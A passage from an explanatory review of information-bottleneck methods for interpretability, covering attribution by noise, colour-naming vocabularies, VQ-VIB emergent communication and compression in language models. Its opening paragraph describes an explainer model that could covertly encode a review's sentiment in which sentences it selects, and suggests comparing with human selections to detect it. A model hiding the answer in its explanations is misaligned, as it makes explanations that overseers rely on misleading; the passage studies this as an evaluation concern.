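The explainer reads the whole document, so its choice of sentences can reveal the answer. For example, it could identify a review's sentiment, then keep the first sentence if the review is positive and the last if it is negative. A firm choice of two sentences in ten already uses 5.0 nats, and signalling one of two equally common answers takes only 0.69, so the penalty does not prevent this. Comparing the selected sentences with those marked by humans is one way to detect it.

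### Adding noise to find the important regions

Instead of deleting parts of the input, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, added noise inside a trained image classifier. At one layer, they replaced each internal value R with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as R. At λ = 1 the signal passes untouched, and at λ = 0 only noise remains. For each image, they adjusted the values of λ to minimise the cross-entropy for the correct label plus β times the rate. The remaining rate at each location, in bits, forms a heatmap over the image.

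Because the rate is an upper bound on information, a region that scores zero is not needed for the prediction, though the original network may still use it without added noise. Schulz and colleagues compared the heatmaps with boxes that people had drawn around the main object. For a box of n pixels, they measured the share of the n highest-scoring pixels that fell inside it. The table gives results for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with β in units of 1/k, where k is the number of values in the layer.

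| β | Rate per value | Accuracy | Share inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/k | 0.248 | 100% | 0.606 |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 98.4% | 0.620 |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 42.7% | 0.574 |

The best competing method scored 0.468 and random heatmaps 0.167. The match with the boxes was best at the middle weight, but it was almost as good at the highest weight, where accuracy collapsed. Accuracy at the lower weights exceeds the unmodified network's 76.0% because the method fits each mask to the correct label and so hides evidence for wrong answers.

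A human-drawn box is an imperfect reference for judging heatmaps. If a network recognises locomotives by the rails beneath them, an accurate heatmap will highlight the rails and score badly, because they lie outside the box drawn around the locomotive.

VIBI, rationales and noise maps help explain a single prediction by showing which parts of an input support it, but they don't make the hidden code readable. Paranjape and colleagues masked sentences because an ordinary VIB code is a continuous vector that people cannot interpret.

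### How languages divide up colours

A code with a limited set of symbols may be easier to read than a continuous vector, and human vocabularies are such codes. In 2018, Zaslavsky, Kemp, Regier and Tishby applied the information bottleneck to colour words. In their model, a speaker perceives a colour with some uncertainty and says a word, and a listener tries to recover the colour from that word. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) measures a vocabulary's complexity by the information its words carry about the speaker's mental representation, and its accuracy by the information they carry about the colour itself.

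The World Color Survey, a dataset of colour naming in 110 languages, uses 330 colour samples. If all the samples were equally common, a separate word for each would take 8.4 bits, while six equally common words with sharp boundaries would take 2.6 bits. The bottleneck weight β sets the trade-off between accuracy and compression, and as it falls, the best vocabulary makes more distinctions.

Zaslavsky and colleagues found that real languages come close to the best achievable trade-off between accuracy and compression. The ideal vocabularies also often resemble real ones. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) adds that the theory explains why blurred category boundaries can be efficient, and that lowering β roughly reproduces the order in which languages are thought to gain colour terms. It reports a similar pattern for some features of animal names.

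This is the best evidence that compression can produce categories people already use, but the theory builds in human perception by measuring colours in CIELAB, a coordinate system designed so that distances match the differences people see. With another measure of similarity, the same objective would favour other categories. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018) suggested using the principle to give machines human-like representations of colour.

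### A code with a vocabulary

In *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022) developed a neural version called vector-quantised VIB (VQ-VIB). The encoder draws a point z as in ordinary VIB, then replaces it with the nearest entry c in a learned list of vectors called the codebook. Each entry acts as a word, which a listener network uses to perform a task and a decoder uses to try to reconstruct the original input.

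Leaving out some terms that keep the codebook stable, training maximises

λ_U × task reward − λ_I × reconstruction error − λ_C × KL[q(z|x) ‖ r(z)].

The weights set the importance of usefulness, informativeness and simplicity. λ_C has the same role as β, and the KL term still bounds the information in the word, because replacing z with the nearest entry cannot add information. Rewarding usefulness alone can produce words that work for only one task. Rewarding informativeness alone produces a vocabulary too complex for people, and rewarding simplicity alone leads to no communication at all.

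In the workshop paper *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, the same group (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2022) tested VQ-VIB on a colour game. The speaker saw a target colour, and the listener had to use the speaker's word to tell it from another colour. As λ_C rose during training, the number of words fell and categories such as yellow and orange merged. The vocabularies stayed close to the theoretical frontier across five random starts.

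Distances between the words' codebook vectors also closely tracked distances between the colours they described, with an r² of 0.97. The r² was 0.76 for a code that gives each word its own on–off unit, but such a code can only show whether two words are the same or different. A person could therefore read a plot of the VQ-VIB vocabulary by looking at which words lie near each other, even if the axes have no meaning.

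For each of the 110 languages, Tucker and colleagues then found the training stage whose vocabulary matched that language best. Matching different languages required different levels of compression. Because they searched for the best match for each language, the result shows that human-like vocabularies occur along the sweep, not that one setting of the weight predicts them.

Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*, moved from colours to about 25,000 photographs. The speaker had to indicate one of two objects in a photograph, and neither network saw any human words. They trained 270 pairs of networks with different weights, then compared the networks' vocabularies with the names English speakers had given the same objects.

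| What training rewarded | Correct choices | Mismatch with English | Difference in vocabulary size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness only | 95% | 0.84 | 559 words |
| Informativeness only | 83% | 0.60 | 1,687 words |
| Simplicity only | 58% | 0.99 | 381 words |
| Mixture closest to English | 72% | 0.55 | 22 words |

The closest match to English had task accuracy 23 percentage points lower than training for usefulness alone. Most of the resemblance came from informativeness, which alone reduced the mismatch to 0.60. Adding a small penalty on complexity and a small reward for usefulness reduced it only to 0.55, but brought the vocabulary to about the right size.

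The best mixture put 98% of the weight on informativeness, 1.5% on simplicity and 0.5% on usefulness. The terms have different units, so these weights don't show their relative importance. Gualdoni and colleagues picked this mixture for its match with English, but the mismatch of 0.55 is still large. An English speaker would recognise some of the categories but could not read the code directly.

A vocabulary that suits people may have other benefits. *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints* reports that stronger pressure for informativeness helped VQ-VIB networks handle harder tasks and unfamiliar inputs.

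### Can people choose the right level of detail?

The best vocabulary depends on the task. A birdwatcher needs the word "sparrow", while a small child may need only "red bird". *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions* (Peng, Tucker and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can pick the right level of abstraction for a network. The researchers trained encoders on detailed categories, then gradually strengthened compression until the codes became useless, saving versions along the way. For each saved encoder, they trained a new classifier on a coarser task with very few labelled examples.

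One task was to sort the ten kinds of clothing in FashionMNIST into tops, shoes and other items. With one labelled example per group, accuracy rose to about 70% as compression increased, then fell. A β-VAE peaked at 40% and the earlier form of VQ-VIB at 55%. Compression helps because the classifier has fewer codebook entries to learn. If all shirts share one entry, a single labelled shirt is enough to classify the rest.

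The same pattern appeared when the task was to separate living from non-living things in CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, or to separate plants, animals and fungi in nature photographs. But when the task was to sort the CIFAR-100 images into 20 groups, any added compression lowered accuracy. With 50 examples per group, the most detailed encoders were close to the best, and with still more data, β-VAEs outperformed the new method. Strong compression was therefore most useful for coarse tasks with few labels.

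The merged categories did not always match the human ones. At high compression, one FashionMNIST entry covered T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses, although the task counted dresses as "other". The match was better for the nature photographs, where a code with two entries roughly separated plants from animals.

The most successful version also departed from VIB by penalising uncertainty about which codebook entry each image should receive, instead of the KL rate. On its own, that penalty rewards a precise choice and does not limit I(X;Z). It probably simplified the code because a network can be most certain when it uses a few entries that lie far apart. The results support limiting the vocabulary, but they are weaker evidence about the usual bottleneck weight.

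Peng, Tucker and colleagues then asked 80 people to choose the best of four saved FashionMNIST encoders for a given grouping, so random choice would be correct 25% of the time. The encoders came from either the new method or the earlier VQ-VIB, and each person saw either example images for the codebook entries or a plot of reconstruction error. For the grouping into tops, shoes and other items, 55% of those who saw the new method's images chose correctly, compared with 10% of those who saw its error plot.

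Each condition had 20 people, so those figures represent 11 people and two. The error plot also misled people, who tended to choose the encoder with the lowest error, which was wrong for this question. People shown images from the earlier VQ-VIB did not beat chance, so a discrete code is not automatically readable. In the other two questions, the most detailed encoder was correct, and people did well whatever they saw.

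The amount of compression alone doesn't determine whether a simplified description suits its user. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023), which tested such descriptions on people, shows that two descriptions of equal complexity can differ in how well they preserve what matters for a task. For example, a map divided into vertical strips keeps east–west position but loses north–south position.

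### Evidence from language models

There is little evidence on whether VIB makes the hidden states of large language models easier to interpret. Paranjape and colleagues used BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, and applied their penalty to the choice of sentences, not to the model's internal representations. *VIB-Probe* (2026) uses VIB to detect and reduce hallucinations in models that combine images and text, and lists earlier uses of VIB in parsing and in fine-tuning with little data. A hallucination detector can be accurate even if nobody understands the code it relies on, so its accuracy would not show that the code is interpretable.

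In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) measured the compression that arises in large language models during ordinary training. They found that pre-training brings models close to the bottleneck's theoretical limit for predicting text. Model families compress differently, and how close a model comes to the limit predicts its performance on many benchmarks.

Nobody varied a bottleneck weight in these models, so the results can't show whether stronger compression would make them easier to understand. A model close to the limit isn't necessarily readable either, because reversibly scrambling its code would leave it just as close.
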